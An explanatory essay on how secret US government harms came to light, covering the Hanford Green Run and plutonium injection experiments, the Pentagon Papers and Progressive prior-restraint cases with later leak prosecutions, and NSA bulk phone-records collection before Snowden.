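After the first Soviet nuclear test in August 1949, the US Air Force wanted to find the plants that made Soviet plutonium. Such plants dissolve used reactor fuel in acid, which releases radioactive gases that a sensitive instrument might detect from a distance. The American plant at Hanford, in Washington State, normally released too little of these gases for a realistic test of this method. Its operators usually let fuel cool for at least 90 days and passed the exhaust through scrubbers. Iodine-131, one of the gases, loses half its radioactivity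 every eight days, so less than a thousandth remains after 90 days.

On the night of December 2–3, 1949, operators at Hanford dissolved fuel that had cooled for only 16 days, so a quarter of its iodine-131 remained, and they left the scrubbers off. They called it the Green Run because fuel cooled so briefly was "green". ACHRE's *What We Now Know* reports that it released roughly 8,000 curies of iodine-131 (a curie is 37 billion radioactive decays per second), almost certainly more than Hanford had released on any other day. The planners had predicted about half as much.

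The weather was also worse than planned, and the cloud stayed over the area for several days. Radioactivity on plants reached 400 times the level then considered permissible on a permanent basis. The neighbors received no warning. Nobody yet knew that people, especially children, would take in the iodine mainly through milk from cows on contaminated pasture. Herbert Parker, Hanford's manager, called the risk to personnel "negligible" but reported that his safety staff would resist repeating the release.

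The Green Run accounted for a small part of the radioactive material that Hanford's neighbors unknowingly breathed and ate. Between 1944 and 1947, the plant's routine operations had released nearly 685,000 curies of radioactive iodine, about 80 times as much as the Green Run. Hanford's scientists knew that iodine was settling on the surrounding farms. In 1946 Karl Herde, a Hanford biologist, posed as an animal specialist from the Department of Agriculture and toured farms with two security agents. He held his instrument over the animals' thyroids while the agents distracted the farmers.

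ACHRE accepted that the purpose of the Green Run had to be secret, since the Soviet Union could have taken countermeasures. But the government announced that many bomb tests were hazardous without revealing how the bombs worked, and a warning without details might have let people near Hanford stay indoors. ACHRE could not say whether such a warning would have been safe. It also found little evidence that the test was useful. A 1952 AEC report on detection methods mentioned the Green Run only in a list of occasions when a particular instrument was used.

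In 1984 Karen Dorn Steele, a reporter in Spokane, began writing about cancers in farm families across the river from Hanford, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Environmental Studies*. In February 1986, after requests from activists, the Department of Energy released 19,000 pages on the plant's early years, in which reporters and residents found references to the Green Run. In The Spokesman-Review's *Nagasaki bomb was the opening act of Hanford’s nuclear mission*, the reporter who broke the story recalls public outrage and a classified briefing for the region's members of Congress, one of whom insisted on the release of more information.

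The government declassified most of the test report in 1989, after several requests under the Freedom of Information Act. GAO's *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1993) listed twelve more planned radiation releases at other sites. ACHRE reported that further searches by the Defense and Energy departments raised the total to several hundred.

### How the injections became public

In 1967 Patricia Durbin, a radiobiologist at Berkeley, learned that one of the injected patients had lived for 20 years. She looked for the others, pressed the AEC to declassify the main report, and in 1972 published a paper noting that four patients were still alive.

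Argonne then started a follow-up study to measure how much plutonium remained in the survivors and in the bones of the dead. A December 1972 memo told staff that outside their own center "we will never use the word 'plutonium'" about these cases, although the word had been public for 27 years. The researchers did not tell the survivors why they wanted to examine them. They told relatives that the injections had been a treatment and that the dead needed to be exhumed to analyze an "unknown" mixture of radioactive isotopes. In December 1973, Stehney forwarded an account of the work to the laboratory's review committee for human research (*Summary of Center for Human Radiobiology (CHR) Studies of Plutonium Cases*, 1973).

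The AEC opened an inquiry in 1974. Its investigators found evidence of consent in only one of 16 surviving patient charts, Allen's, and concluded that Argonne had not obtained informed consent for the follow-up either. Four of the patients were still alive, and the AEC asked their doctors to tell them about the plutonium. Three did, and the fourth decided that the news would harm his patient's health. The AEC's staff knew that doctors had injected other patients with uranium and polonium, but the inquiry did not cover those injections.

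Congress became involved in 1984, when Representative Richard Ottinger asked the Department of Energy for a list of its experiments on people. His successor as subcommittee chairman, Edward Markey, published the results in a staff report in October 1986. The report described 31 experiments on about 695 people. In two of them, researchers had irradiated the testicles of 131 prisoners in Oregon and Washington. In another, scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had given radium or thorium to 20 people aged 63 to 83.

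Markey wanted the Energy Department to trace the subjects, study their health and compensate them. Energy Secretary John Herrington replied in February 1987 that there was no reason to do any of this. But according to a 1994 memo by Markey's staff, the department had already contacted Allen, the last living plutonium patient, and was trying to reach Simeon Shaw's family in Australia. The letters to Australia did not mention plutonium. The report attracted little further attention.

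In November 1993 Eileen Welsome of the *Albuquerque Tribune* identified five of the 18 patients and described their families' shock. Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary, whose department was already reviewing its secret nuclear files, said she was appalled. She promised full disclosure and in March 1994 released two boxes of plutonium records with the patients' names removed.

ACHRE had fourteen members, all private citizens, and Clinton ordered agencies to give them any relevant document, secret or not. They heard more than 200 witnesses and, with help from hundreds of officials, reviewed hundreds of thousands of documents. ACHRE's *Executive Summary and Guide to Final Report* (1995) reports that they identified nearly 4,000 government-sponsored radiation experiments on people between 1944 and 1974. They found only fragments of information about most of these, so they studied eight kinds of cases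 in depth.

Most of the experiments used small amounts of radioactive material to follow processes in the body, and probably did adults no physical harm. Some studies raised children's risk of thyroid cancer by more than researchers would now accept, and in several others patients died soon after large doses. The worst toll ACHRE described was among uranium miners, at least several hundred of whom died of lung cancer. The government studied the miners but neither required mine owners to ventilate the shafts nor adequately warned the men.

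The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments found that officials had kept information about experiments secret to avoid embarrassment and lawsuits, and because they worried that the public would misunderstand and turn against their programs. It also found that in 1995 researchers could still conduct secret experiments on people, and that under some conditions they did not need informed consent. It recommended requiring informed consent without exception in all classified research on people, as well as approval by an independent panel of outsiders with security clearances.

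### How much did classification explain?

Classification explains most of the delay for the Green Run. The test report was secret, the gas was invisible, and the story came out within weeks of the files' release. For the injections, the disclosure lag (the time between insiders knowing of a harm and the public learning of it) was 48 years, counting to Welsome's articles. But the main report was declassified 22 years before those articles, and from then on a determined reader could have found Durbin's paper, the 1976 paper and eventually a congressional report.

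Most of the other experiments were never secret. ACHRE found very few cases after about 1950 in which the government classified the existence of radiation research on people, and the AEC openly promoted the use of its radioactive materials in medicine. Researchers fed radioactive iron and calcium to boys at the Fernald School, a Massachusetts institution for children classified as mentally retarded, and published results in the *Journal of Nutrition* in 1954. Others gave radioactive iodine to about 60 children at the nearby Wrentham School, the youngest a year old, and published in *Science* in 1962. Few people outside the field noticed until the end of 1993. The US Public Health Service similarly published papers for decades on the Tuskegee study, in which it left Black men with syphilis untreated.

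These articles caused no scandal partly because of who read them. In the 1940s and 1950s American doctors commonly used patients in research without asking them, so a specialist would have seen nothing unusual. The letter asking parents to consent to the Fernald experiments described the boys as a "group of our brighter patients" and never mentioned radioactive material. The parents were unlikely to read the *Journal of Nutrition*. The head of a state task force that reviewed the Fernald studies later said they had caused "no significant health effects", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Official denied existence of govt radiation*. If so, no illness could have alerted the parents.

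People who do not know they are in an experiment cannot complain about it. Unlike famine victims, who know they are hungry, the plutonium patients felt nothing, and many of the other subjects were dying or lived in institutions. The prisoners did know researchers had irradiated them, and several sued. In 1976 a federal prosecutor asked the AEC's successor to drop its plans for medical follow-up of the prisoners because of the lawsuits, and it did. Haywood had also acted out of fear of lawsuits, but this time there was no need to classify anything.

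Officials also kept information from the public informally. Around 1950 they told participants in discussions of defense-related medical research to keep some of it from the press even though it was not classified. Disorganized records also helped keep the experiments hidden. The records were scattered across the country, often in collections with no obvious connection to radiation, and agencies had lost or destroyed some of them. The department did not report the Fernald studies to Markey, although he had asked about all its experiments on people and the AEC had helped pay for the studies.

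Markey's report contained the main facts about the injections seven years before Welsome's articles. But it identified the experiment as "Category 1.001, Number 1" and named none of the patients. Withholding the names protected their privacy, for good reason, but it also kept readers from recognizing a father or a neighbor and relatives from speaking to reporters. Markey told a House committee in 1994 that Welsome had "put a human face on the issue". His report still helped Welsome, who called a set of documents from his staff "the key" to starting her investigation.

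The politics had also changed by 1993. The Cold War was over, and O'Leary wanted to open the files. Herrington could have done much of what she did in 1987, and Welsome's articles might have achieved less if they had appeared while he was in office. But politics cannot be the whole explanation, because the Green Run caused an outcry in 1986, during Herrington's tenure. The Hanford documents did not name victims either, but they did name places, and people in Spokane and Walla Walla knew where they had been living in December 1949.

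## What did the Pentagon Papers settle about publishing secrets?

The Pentagon Papers were a secret government history of the Vietnam War that Daniel Ellsberg, one of its authors, gave to newspapers in 1971. The government asked the courts to stop the newspapers from printing it, but the Supreme Court refused. That ruling is the main reason American judges almost never ban the publication of a secret in advance. But several justices thought the government might still prosecute the newspapers afterwards, and the ruling did not protect Ellsberg.

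### The study and the man who copied it

In June 1967, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara ordered an internal history of American decisions on Vietnam since 1945. Over a year and a half, about three dozen analysts produced 47 volumes totaling some 7,000 pages. The history was marked Top Secret, and the Pentagon made only fifteen copies.

The analysts found that officials were often much gloomier in private than in public and concealed how the war was growing. In his 1964 presidential campaign, Lyndon Johnson opposed widening the war while his officials were running covert raids on North Vietnam's coast and planning to bomb the country. Historians still argue about when he decided to bomb. In April 1965 he let the marines in South Vietnam go on the offensive and told officials to avoid publicity about the change.

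The study also contained a warning from outside scientists. In 1966 JASON, a group of academics who advised the Pentagon, concluded that bombing North Vietnam had produced no measurable direct effect on its ability to keep up the fighting in the South. The report impressed McNamara, but voters could not read it, and the bombing continued until late 1968.

Ellsberg, a former marine and Pentagon official, worked at the RAND Corporation, a research organization that held copies of the study. In October 1969 he began photocopying it at night with a former colleague, Anthony Russo. He took it to Congress before the press. The Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say in legislative proceedings, so a senator could have read the study aloud there without risking prison. Ellsberg gave parts of it to J. William Fulbright, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations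 Committee and opposed the war. Fulbright formally asked the Defense Department for the study. The department refused, and Fulbright did not release the parts he had. George McGovern, an antiwar presidential candidate, also declined to make the study public.

In March 1971 Ellsberg turned to Neil Sheehan, a reporter at the *New York Times*. Ellsberg held back four volumes on peace negotiations to avoid disrupting diplomacy. By the time Sheehan's first article appeared, more than 50,000 Americans had died in the war. Ellsberg later said he regretted not releasing documents in 1964 or 1965, when they might have influenced the decision to escalate.

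### From the first article to the ruling

The *Times* published that article on Sunday, June 13, 1971. The next evening Attorney General John Mitchell asked the paper to stop publishing and return the documents. It refused, and on June 15 Judge Murray Gurfein in New York ordered it to stop while he considered the case. Ellsberg got a copy to the *Washington Post*, which began its own series on June 18, and the government sued the *Post* too. Judges also restrained the *Boston Globe* and the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch*, but each time a court stopped one paper, others kept publishing.

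The government tried to argue its case without revealing more secrets. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Unnecessary Secrets*, Justice Department lawyers at one closed hearing in Washington had brown paper taped over the windows of the courtroom door in case reporters in the hallway could read lips. In New York, Judge Gurfein decided that publishing these historical documents would not seriously breach national security. An appeals court there told him to look again at the items that worried the government most, while an appeals court in Washington ruled for the *Post*. The Supreme Court heard both cases on Saturday, June 26.

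On the night of June 29, Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska called a meeting of his subcommittee on public buildings, read from the study for hours and put thousands of pages into the record, which Fulbright had not done. The next day the U.S. Supreme Court (1971) ruled 6–3 for the newspapers in *New York Times Co. v. United States*.

### What the justices decided and left open

The Court's joint opinion is only three paragraphs long. The Court held that any prior restraint is presumed unconstitutional, that the government bears a heavy burden in justifying one, and that the government had not met that burden. All nine justices also wrote separate opinions, and they disagreed about what would have justified a restraint.

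Hugo Black and William O. Douglas thought that judges could never ban publication of the news. William Brennan would have allowed a ban only if the government proved that publication would "inevitably, directly, and immediately" cause something like the loss of a troopship at sea. He applied this test even to temporary orders, so he thought Gurfein had violated the Constitution by making the *Times* wait. The government had argued throughout that publication "could" or "might" do harm, and Brennan held that such conjecture was never enough.

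Potter Stewart and Byron White were more sympathetic to the government. Stewart was convinced that officials were right to want some of the documents kept secret. He voted for the newspapers because he could not say that disclosing any of them would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. Lawyers generally treat his wording as the working test. A Top Secret stamp does not meet that test, because an official can apply it when damage is reasonably expected, while Stewart required damage to be practically certain and immediate.

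White believed that publication would do substantial damage, and he warned the newspapers that they could still be prosecuted even though they had won this case. For example, the criminal law bans publishing certain classified information about codes and communications intelligence, and White wrote that he would have "no difficulty" upholding convictions under such laws. Chief Justice Warren Burger, who dissented, agreed with much of this. Douglas disagreed. The Espionage Act's main provision punishes anyone who "communicates" defense information, while other sections explicitly mention publishing, and he inferred that Congress had meant to exempt the press from that provision. The Court did not settle the point, and the government never charged either newspaper.

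The justices also left open whether Congress could authorize bans. Thurgood Marshall voted for the newspapers because Congress had refused in 1917 and 1957 to make such publication a crime, and he thought judges should not supply a power that Congress had withheld. White said the government had failed to justify a ban "at least in the absence of" a suitably limited law allowing one. If Congress had passed such a law and both men had accepted it, they could have joined the three dissenters to form a majority for the government.

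Burger's main complaint was haste. He wrote that no judge in the case knew all the facts, and that the *Times*, which had spent three or four months studying the documents, could have let the government review them before the paper published them. His complaint was fair, since the Court took and decided the case within a week. But the speed also protected the newspapers, because a ban lasting through a normal trial would have kept the study from readers for months even if the government lost.

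Solicitor General Erwin Griswold argued for the ban before the Supreme Court and, in a sealed brief, listed eleven items as especially dangerous. But in 1989 he wrote in the *Washington Post* that he had never seen any trace of a threat to national security from the publication. He added that anyone with much experience of classified material soon sees that officials classify far too much and mostly want to avoid embarrassment. The director of the National Security Archive, which collects declassified records, still cites that remark.

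Griswold's testimony is more credible because he had no reason to flatter the side that beat him. However, publication did not fully test his original fears, because his eleven items included the volumes on negotiations, which Ellsberg had never given to the newspapers. Griswold also made exceptions for plans and negotiations still under way and for the details of weapons systems.

### The hydrogen bomb article

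Eight years later a judge did ban an article about the hydrogen bomb. Howard Morland, a former Air Force pilot who campaigned against nuclear weapons, wrote it after working out roughly how the bomb's parts are arranged. He had no security clearance and relied on interviews, factory tours and published sources rather than leaked documents. He wanted to show that secrecy was keeping citizens out of decisions about nuclear weapons. In early 1979 his editors at *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, sent a draft to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy. The department replied that the draft contained Restricted Data and sued when the magazine refused to remove that material.

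Judge Robert Warren issued the ban in March 1979, in *United States v. The Progressive*. He accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb from Morland's article alone, because it would also take a large industry and a supply of nuclear material. But he thought the article might help a medium-sized country build one sooner. He recognized that a mistaken ban would infringe the magazine's freedom of speech, but he was not willing to risk contributing to a nuclear war by allowing publication.

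Warren treated Morland's article differently from the Pentagon Papers partly because the papers described events that were at least three years old, and the government had never shown convincingly how publishing them would hurt the country. A bomb design does not go out of date in the same way. The Atomic Energy Act was also the kind of law that White and Marshall had looked for in 1971. It lets the government ask a judge to stop someone from disclosing Restricted Data, whether the information came from government files or a private citizen worked it out independently.

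Scientists gave Warren conflicting advice, which he had no way of judging for himself. The physicist Hans Bethe supported the government. Others said that any competent physicist could find the same ideas in libraries. The editors could not answer all the evidence against them, because some of it was secret and they refused clearances that would have required them to keep silent.

An appeals court heard the case on September 13, 1979, but never decided it. Three days later a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by Charles Hansen, an amateur researcher, that contained much of the same information as Morland's article. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article in November. The ban had lasted about six months and had not kept the idea secret. No higher court has ruled on whether Warren was right.

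The case is discouraging for anyone with a technical warning about a nuclear weapon. Warren saw no plausible reason why the public needed technical details to debate nuclear policy. He may have been right about how a hydrogen bomb works, but debating a hazard often does require such details. Outside experts can't check a claim that a warhead might go off in a fire unless they know something about how it is built, just as the staff at Oak Ridge needed Feynman's reasons as well as his rules. A judge is therefore most likely to suppress the facts that would make the warning believable. Publishing a history of bad decisions is easier to defend, because an enemy can do little with decisions that are over.

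Most technical secrets are not Restricted Data, though. If a newspaper learned that an Army missile's propellant was breaking down, the government could not rely on the Atomic Energy Act and would have to meet something like Stewart's test. It would have trouble proving that an article about fires in storage would surely cause immediate and irreparable damage, especially if the Army could move the missiles. The newspaper would have a harder time finding an engineer willing to talk than defeating an injunction.

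### What happened to the sources

The government charged Ellsberg under the Espionage Act and other laws, and he faced up to 115 years in prison. At his trial in Los Angeles in 1973, his lawyer asked him why he had copied the study, but the judge, Matthew Byrne, would not let him answer. Byrne dismissed all the charges against Ellsberg and Russo on May 11 because of government misconduct. Men working for the White House had broken into the office of Ellsberg's psychiatrist, looking for material to discredit him. The FBI had overheard Ellsberg on a wiretap, and the government could not find the records. One of President Richard Nixon's top aides had also approached Byrne during the trial about becoming director of the FBI. The case therefore ended without a ruling on whether a person who leaks to the press can be guilty of espionage.

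Later courts decided that the government can prosecute people who leak secrets to the press. In 1985 a jury convicted Samuel Morison, a Navy intelligence analyst, of sending satellite photographs of a Soviet shipyard to a British magazine, and a federal appeals court upheld the conviction in 1988. Such prosecutions remained rare until Barack Obama's presidency, when the government charged more people under the Espionage Act for leaks than it had under all earlier presidents combined. Those charged included Thomas Drake and Edward Snowden. Chelsea Manning, a soldier who gave military and diplomatic files to the website WikiLeaks, was sentenced to 35 years and served seven. Reality Winner, a contractor, was sentenced to more than five years in 2018 for mailing reporters a single report on Russian attempts to hack American election officials.

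Publishers have been much safer. In 1942 the government investigated the *Chicago Tribune* for a story implying that the Navy had read Japanese messages before the Battle of Midway, but it backed off from an indictment, as The Hill's *The morality of government secrecy versus transparency* recounts. In 2019 the government went further and charged Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, with 17 counts under the Espionage Act, some of them for publishing documents. Assange pleaded guilty in June 2024 to one count of conspiring to obtain and disclose defense information and went home to Australia after five years in a London prison. Because he made a deal, no appeals court ruled on whether the Constitution protects a publisher in his position, and newspapers' lawyers still have to take White's 1971 warning seriously.

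Prosecutors can also try to identify a leaker through the reporter. In *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972) the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the First Amendment gives reporters no right to refuse to testify before a grand jury about their sources. In 2013 the Fourth Circuit applied the same reasoning to the criminal trial of a former CIA officer. That appeals court covers Virginia and Maryland, where the Pentagon, the CIA and the National Security Agency have their headquarters. For years the Justice Department's rules protected reporters more than the courts did, generally requiring prosecutors to try other sources of information first. But a later administration can rewrite such rules. In April 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi withdrew Biden-era limits that had stopped prosecutors from seizing reporters' records in most leak cases.

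In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon also introduced a policy under which reporters could lose their building passes for seeking information it had not approved for release. Dozens handed in their badges in protest, according to Mother Jones' *Judge Sides With New York Times Against Pentagon’s Press Restrictions* (2026). In March 2026, Judge Paul Friedman struck down key parts of the policy and wrote that the U.S. war with Iran made it more important for the public to hear from a variety of sources.

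In January 2026, FBI agents investigating a government contractor searched the Virginia home of *Washington Post* reporter Hannah Natanson and took her electronic devices. The Privacy Protection Act of 1980 severely limits such searches. William Porter, the magistrate who approved the warrant, later rebuked the government's lawyers for not mentioning that law in their application (U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, 2026). He decided that the court would search the devices itself, and compared letting the Justice Department do it to putting a fox in charge of a henhouse. The department appealed in March (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, 2026).

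That summer the secret in dispute was itself a security warning. On July 8 the *Times* published the first of two articles about security concerns that had led the Secret Service to keep President Trump from flying home from Turkey on his new plane, a gift from Qatar. Michigan Public's *Justice Dept. drops 'New York Times' subpoenas under pressure from judge* (2026) reports that two days later the government issued subpoenas demanding that *Times* journalists testify. It also asked phone companies for their records. The Justice Department withdrew the subpoenas after Judge Arun Subramanian criticized almost every part of the government's approach at a hearing on July 23. But its search for the sources continues, according to Axios' *DOJ drops New York Times subpoenas over Air Force 1 reports* (2026). Trump said the next day that the government was after "leakers," not journalists, according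 to the Washington Examiner's *Trump defends New York Times subpoenas as judge seeks internal DOJ communications*.

In another case, prosecutors subpoenaed Matthew Cole in February 2026 for his testimony and two years of notes, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Freelance reporter subpoenaed for testimony, notes in leak investigation* (2026). Cole, a freelancer who helped reveal that Navy SEALs had killed unarmed North Koreans during a failed mission in 2019, is fighting the subpoena. In what may be the same investigation, prosecutors obtained an order requiring LinkedIn to hand over records of a group of journalists' communications. The journalists had worked on nearly 1,000 stories in the 18 months the order covered, as Kunzelman (2026) reports in *Appeals court limits order for LinkedIn to disclose journalists' communications*, and the records would have exposed every confidential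 source who had contacted them through the site.

The Fourth Circuit ruled on the LinkedIn order on November 10, 2026. J. Harvie Wilkinson, who had also sat on the court that upheld Morison's conviction, wrote the unanimous opinion. He called the order "substantially overbroad" and sent it back to the trial judge to narrow. The judges objected that the order would expose people who had talked to the journalists about other things, but they refused LinkedIn's request to cancel it altogether and left prosecutors free to keep looking for whoever had described the secret mission. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press expects the opinion to quickly become one of the leading ones in the field (*Federal appeals court blocks broad demand for journalist records in leak investigation*, 2026).

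## Why did official oversight not reveal NSA bulk collection before Snowden did?

On June 5, 2013, the British newspaper the *Guardian* published a secret court order that required the phone company Verizon to give its customers' call records every day to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had given the order to reporters. The NSA had by then been collecting phone records in bulk for more than eleven years. Judges had renewed the program about every 90 days since 2006, and members of four congressional committees knew about it, but secrecy rules kept both groups from describing it to the public.

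### How a search spread from one number

President George W. Bush secretly authorized the collection in October 2001, after the September 11 attacks. The NSA gathered metadata, meaning the phone numbers on each call and its date, time and length, but not what anyone said, and kept the records for five years. The fullest public account is the *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog whose five members had access to the classified files.

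In May 2006 the government moved the program from Bush's own authority to Section 215 of the Patriot Act, the antiterrorism law of 2001. Under Section 215, the FBI can get a court order for business records if there are reasonable grounds to believe they are "relevant to an authorized investigation". The government's lawyers argued in secret that essentially all phone records were relevant, because the NSA could find terrorists' calls only by searching a complete collection. An ordinary reader of the law might picture an agent asking for one suspect's car rental contract. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board called the lawyers' argument circular, since any kind of record would become relevant once the government built a tool to search all of it. The board also pointed out that Section 215 lets the FBI obtain records but does not authorize the NSA to collect anything.

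Before analysts could search the records for a phone number's contacts, one of 22 NSA officials had to find a reasonable suspicion that the number was associated with a terrorist group. Software then found every number that had been in contact with it, every number in contact with those, and so on for up to three steps. If each number added 75 new ones, the first step would yield 75 numbers, the second 5,625, and the third 421,875. Real totals would be lower because friends share contacts.

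The NSA started from just under 300 numbers in 2012, and on the same assumptions, the board estimated that the results would cover more than 120 million phone numbers. These could include the number of someone who used the same dentist as a suspect's cousin. Late that year the court let the NSA put such results in a separate database, where analysts could look up any number for foreign intelligence purposes without suspecting a link to terrorism.

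### The secret court and the committees

Congress created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court in 1978 to approve wiretaps on particular people, and its judges normally heard only from the government. Former judges told the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board that this worked well for individual wiretaps, but that they would have made better decisions about whole programs if someone had argued the other side. When Judge Malcolm Howard approved the phone records program in May 2006, he signed a ten-page order without an opinion explaining why Section 215 of the Patriot Act allowed it. No judge on the court wrote such an opinion until August 2013, after the leak. The government's 2006 application had not discussed a separate privacy law that limits when phone companies may share customers' records. The companies knew about the program, but the court's orders forbade them to reveal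 it.

The court did learn of serious violations, because government lawyers reported them. In January 2009 they found that the NSA was automatically comparing incoming records with an "alert list" of nearly 18,000 phone numbers, fewer than 2,000 of which had passed the suspicion test. It had done so every day since the court first approved the program. The NSA's director, Keith Alexander, explained that no one person had fully understood how the system worked. Judge Reggie Walton wrote that he no longer had confidence in the government's efforts to comply, and for about six months he made the NSA get the court's approval before searching for a number. His orders were secret too, so the public did not find out about the more than two years of failed safeguards.

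Congress could have objected in 2010 and again in 2011, when Section 215 would have expired without an extension. Before each vote, the intelligence and judiciary committees received the court's original order and the government's application. Other members could at most read a five-page summary in a secure room, and they had to leave their notes behind. The summary mentioned that the orders covered "substantially all" of the calls handled by certain companies, but it contained no legal analysis and did not mention that a single search could give access to the records of thousands of people. In 2011 the House intelligence committee did not share the summary with the rest of the House.

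The government later argued that Congress had accepted its interpretation of Section 215 by extending the law. The board rejected this argument, partly because most legislators had not been allowed to read the interpretation.

### What two senators could say

Senators Ron Wyden of Oregon and Mark Udall of Colorado, both members of the Senate intelligence committee, objected to the bulk collection program. On May 26, 2011, Wyden warned the Senate that when Americans found out how their government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act, "they will be stunned and they will be angry." He said it was almost as if there were two Patriot Acts, and many members of Congress had not read the one that mattered. The full speech, published by his office as *Wyden Says Official Interpretations of Patriot Act Must be Made Public* (2011), never mentions phone records. Wyden accepted that intelligence methods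 should often stay secret and asked only that the government disclose how it interpreted the law.

Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Udall proposed an amendment that would have required the attorney general to publish the government's interpretation of the Patriot Act without describing any particular program. The Senate never voted on it, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2011). Instead, the chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee promised a hearing.

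Outsiders nearly worked out the secret from the senators' hints. Udall mentioned access to "a cellphone company's phone records", and one observer guessed at a "communication-records dragnet", according to a news story reposted in Infowarrior's *There’s a Secret Patriot Act, Senator Says*. But a Justice Department official had told Congress about much narrower requests, such as hotel and car rental records, and no outsider could prove that the collection went further. That September, Wyden and Udall complained to the attorney general that his department was misleading the public by comparing Section 215 to a grand jury subpoena, an ordinary demand for documents in a criminal case. Techdirt's *Senators Wyden & Udall To DOJ* (2011) reproduced their letter.

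Wyden could have read the court's order aloud in the Senate, as Mike Gravel did with the Pentagon Papers, and no prosecutor could have charged him. But the Senate can punish members who reveal secrets, and in serious cases expel them. He would probably have lost his seat on the committee, and with it his access to information about later NSA activities.

At a public hearing on March 12, 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected "any type of data at all on millions or hundreds of millions of Americans". Clapper said, "No, sir," and then, "Not wittingly." Wyden had sent him the question a day earlier, and Wyden's staff offered him a chance to correct his answer after the hearing, but he did not. Wyden knew the answer was false but could not say so without revealing the program. After Snowden's leak, Clapper apologized, called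 his answer "clearly erroneous" and said he had been thinking of a different program. The Justice Department never charged him.

### The inspector general and the Supreme Court

The complaint most often cited as a failed warning about NSA surveillance was mainly about wasted money. In September 2002, three retired NSA officials, William Binney, Kirk Wiebe and Ed Loomis, wrote to the Pentagon's inspector general together with Diane Roark, a former staff member of the House intelligence committee. They alleged that the NSA had wasted hundreds of millions of dollars on Trailblazer, a system for finding clues in intercepted communications. They preferred ThinThread, a much cheaper system developed inside the agency and designed to hide the identities of Americans. Thomas Drake, a senior NSA official, gave the investigators information but did not sign the letter, according to Washingtonian's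 *Indictment Continues Obama Administration's War on Leaks* (2011). The three retired officials had first tried and failed to get the congressional inquiry into the September 11 attacks to hear their story, according to the Cato Institute.

Even a thorough investigation of Trailblazer might not have exposed the phone records program. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Requirements for the TRAILBLAZER and THINTHREAD Systems* (2004) took two years to complete and noted that many interviewees had asked for anonymity because they feared reprisals from management. The Pentagon kept the audit secret until June 2011, then released it with much of the text blacked out. NSA managers disputed its findings. Michael Hayden, who ran the agency at the time, maintained that ThinThread could not handle the volume of modern communications, and his lawyers worried that it would collect too much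 information about Americans, according to The Intercept's *Former CIA Analyst Sues Defense Department to Vindicate NSA Whistleblowers* (2017). Outsiders could not judge who was right because the evidence was still secret.

In 2007 FBI agents raided the homes of all five. Drake had talked to a *Baltimore Sun* reporter about the NSA's mismanagement, and in 2010 prosecutors charged him with ten felonies. Most of the Espionage Act charges concerned documents connected with his help to the inspector general, according to POGO's *Inspector General’s Report Backs NSA Whistleblower’s Allegations of Waste*. The case collapsed just before trial, and Drake pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor, misusing a government computer. The judge described the affair as "four years of hell", according to Aftergood (2011), *Handling of Drake Leak Case was “Unconscionable,” Court Said*. Snowden later gave Drake's treatment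 as a reason for not using official channels. Contractors like Snowden also had weaker legal protection than employees when they used those channels.

The courts also did not help people who suspected, but could not prove, that the NSA was watching them. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA*, lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a 2008 law that lets the NSA intercept foreigners' communications without individual warrants. They feared that it was picking up their conversations with people abroad. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed the case 5–4 because they could not show that the government had intercepted their communications or was about to, which was impossible while the list of targets was secret. The government had assured the justices that criminal defendants could bring a challenge instead, because prosecutors would tell them when evidence came from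 this surveillance. Prosecutors had not been doing so, and the Justice Department changed its practice only later that year.

That case did not concern phone records, but anyone who challenged the phone records program would have faced the same problem until Snowden's leak removed it. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which had been a Verizon customer, sued six days after the *Guardian*'s first article, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. The appeals court agreed to hear the case because the plaintiffs "need not speculate" about whether the government had collected their records (quoted in emptywheel, *2nd Circuit Rules Phone Dragnet Exceeds Section 215*, 2015).

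### The stories of 2005 and 2006

James Risen and Eric Lichtblau of the *New York Times* learned in 2004 that the NSA was intercepting some Americans' international calls and emails without warrants. White House officials told the paper's editors that an article would alert terrorists and that government lawyers had approved the program. The editors held the story for about a year, so the government did not need to ask a court to block it. Voters re-elected Bush during that time. The *Times* published the story in December 2005, when Risen was about to reveal the program in a book. Snowden later said the delay was one reason he did not take his files to the *Times*.

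The article did not mention the bulk collection of phone records, but it alarmed the phone companies that were supplying them. Reporters at *USA Today* were also asking about the records by early 2006. According to the board's history, these pressures led the government to seek a court order, so an article based on leaks helped bring the program before a judge for the first time.

In May 2006 *USA Today* reported that the NSA was building a huge database of Americans' calls. The government would not confirm it. Two of the three companies named in the article denied supplying records in bulk, and the newspaper later said it could not establish their role. Readers therefore had a largely accurate account seven years before Snowden's disclosures, but no document to back it up. The disclosure lag was less than five years if it ended with that article, and almost twelve if it ended when the public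 had proof.

### What happened after the leak

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board could hardly have acted earlier. It had no members from January 2008 until August 2012, and its chairman took office a week before the *Guardian*'s first article. It published its findings on whether the phone records had helped to stop terrorism in January 2014.

The NSA could search its own database almost instantly, while requests to phone companies might take days. It also had five years of records, while companies had to keep theirs for only 18 months. But when the board examined the 12 cases that officials presented as successes, it found none involving a threat to the United States in which the program had made a concrete difference to the outcome. In five cases, the records had helped show that a foreign suspect or plot had no American contacts, which saved investigators some effort. In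 one case, they had arguably helped identify an unknown suspect, who had sent money to a terrorist group abroad but was not planning an attack. The FBI might have found him anyway. The board concluded that the program was illegal and should end, though two of its five members disagreed.

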